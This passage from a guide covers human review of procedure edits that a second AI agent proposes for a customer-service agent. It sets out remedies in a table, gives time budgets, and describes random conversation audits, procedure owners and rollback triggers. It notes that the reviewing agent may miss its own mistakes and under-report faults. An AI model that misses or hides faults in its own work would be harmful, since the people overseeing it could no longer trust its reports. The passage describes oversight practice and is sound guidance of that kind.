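A company's approval record shows who accepted a change. Decagon also lets staff see which version of the customer agent handled a conversation, so they can trace a wrongful refund to the edit that caused it. If a manager gives one employee 40 proposals a week and an hour to read them, the manager is responsible for most of what that employee misses, even though the employee's name is on the record. The vendor contract should settle who pays when a draft passes the vendor's tests but is wrong.

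### Ways of organising review

The main remedies deal with different failures.

| Remedy | What it catches best | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Longer review of risky edits | A deleted limit or a new kind of refund | A harmful edit that looks routine |
| Reading whole procedures regularly | Gradual changes of policy and contradictory lines | Faults in tools or in the model's behaviour |
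| Reading random conversations | Common problems that the second agent never raised | Rare problems |
| A named owner for each procedure | Edits that conflict with how the business works | Mistakes that the owner shares |
| Automatic rollback | Sudden, measurable harm after a release | Slow harm, or harm that nobody measures |

Suppose the invented company gets 40 proposals a month. Checking each for 45 minutes would take 30 hours. If eight of them affect payments, personal data, handoffs or tests, the company could spend 45 minutes on each of those and five minutes on each of the rest, which would take just under nine hours. It could spend about three more hours reading ten whole procedures and another three reading 100 random conversations. The total would be about 15 hours, half the time needed to check every proposal equally, and the reading would cover problems that aren't in any proposal.

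The second agent shouldn't decide which edits are risky, because it may not recognise its own mistake. Software can instead apply simple rules, such as requiring the longer review for every edit that changes an amount, a deadline or a handoff rule. The "latest payment" draft would get the longer review because it changes how the agent counts a deadline.

Microsoft's *Design human-in-the-loop workflows* recommends keeping each change by a coding agent small, attaching evidence to it, and sending it to people who know that part of the system. It also recommends a rollback plan for changes with a large effect. Small edits are easier to check, but they can add up without anyone noticing, as the refund deadline shows. A company that asks for small proposals therefore especially needs to read whole procedures. Once a quarter, a reviewer can compare the current text with the company's policy and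 with the version from three months earlier.

Involving a person before the second agent drafts anything can also prevent many narrow patches. *Self-improving agents still need humans* (2026) describes how the developers of goose, a coding agent, do this. Goose compares failed and successful attempts at a task and explains the difference. A person then reads several of these explanations, decides on the general lesson and asks goose to implement it. At the invented company, someone who read both sets of complaints about customers with two plans could ask for one rule that covered them, instead of approving two conflicting lines.

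Employees can also roughly check the second agent by reading random conversations. If they find ten faults and the second agent had already reported only six of them, it is probably missing many others, although ten faults are too few for a precise estimate.

A named owner makes the other remedies easier to carry out. The owner of the refund procedure should be someone who deals with billing and knows about storage payments. Permissions can make it hard to give that person only the access they need. In *More Granular Permissions Set For Procedures*, a July 2026 request on Intercom's forum, JHarlowe complained that Fin couldn't give an employee access to procedures without also exposing workflows and other automation settings. Decagon ties permissions to roles, according to Pahwa.

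Automatic rollback can undo a bad change that the reviewer approved, but only if the company chooses the right trigger. A rule such as "Restore the previous version after any refund above $200 that no person authorised" would undo the change after the first such refund. A trigger based on deflection or satisfaction would never undo the "latest payment" edit, because the customers who were overpaid would be pleased. The refund procedure's owner could find the overpayments by checking 20 refunds against the billing records in the week after the change.
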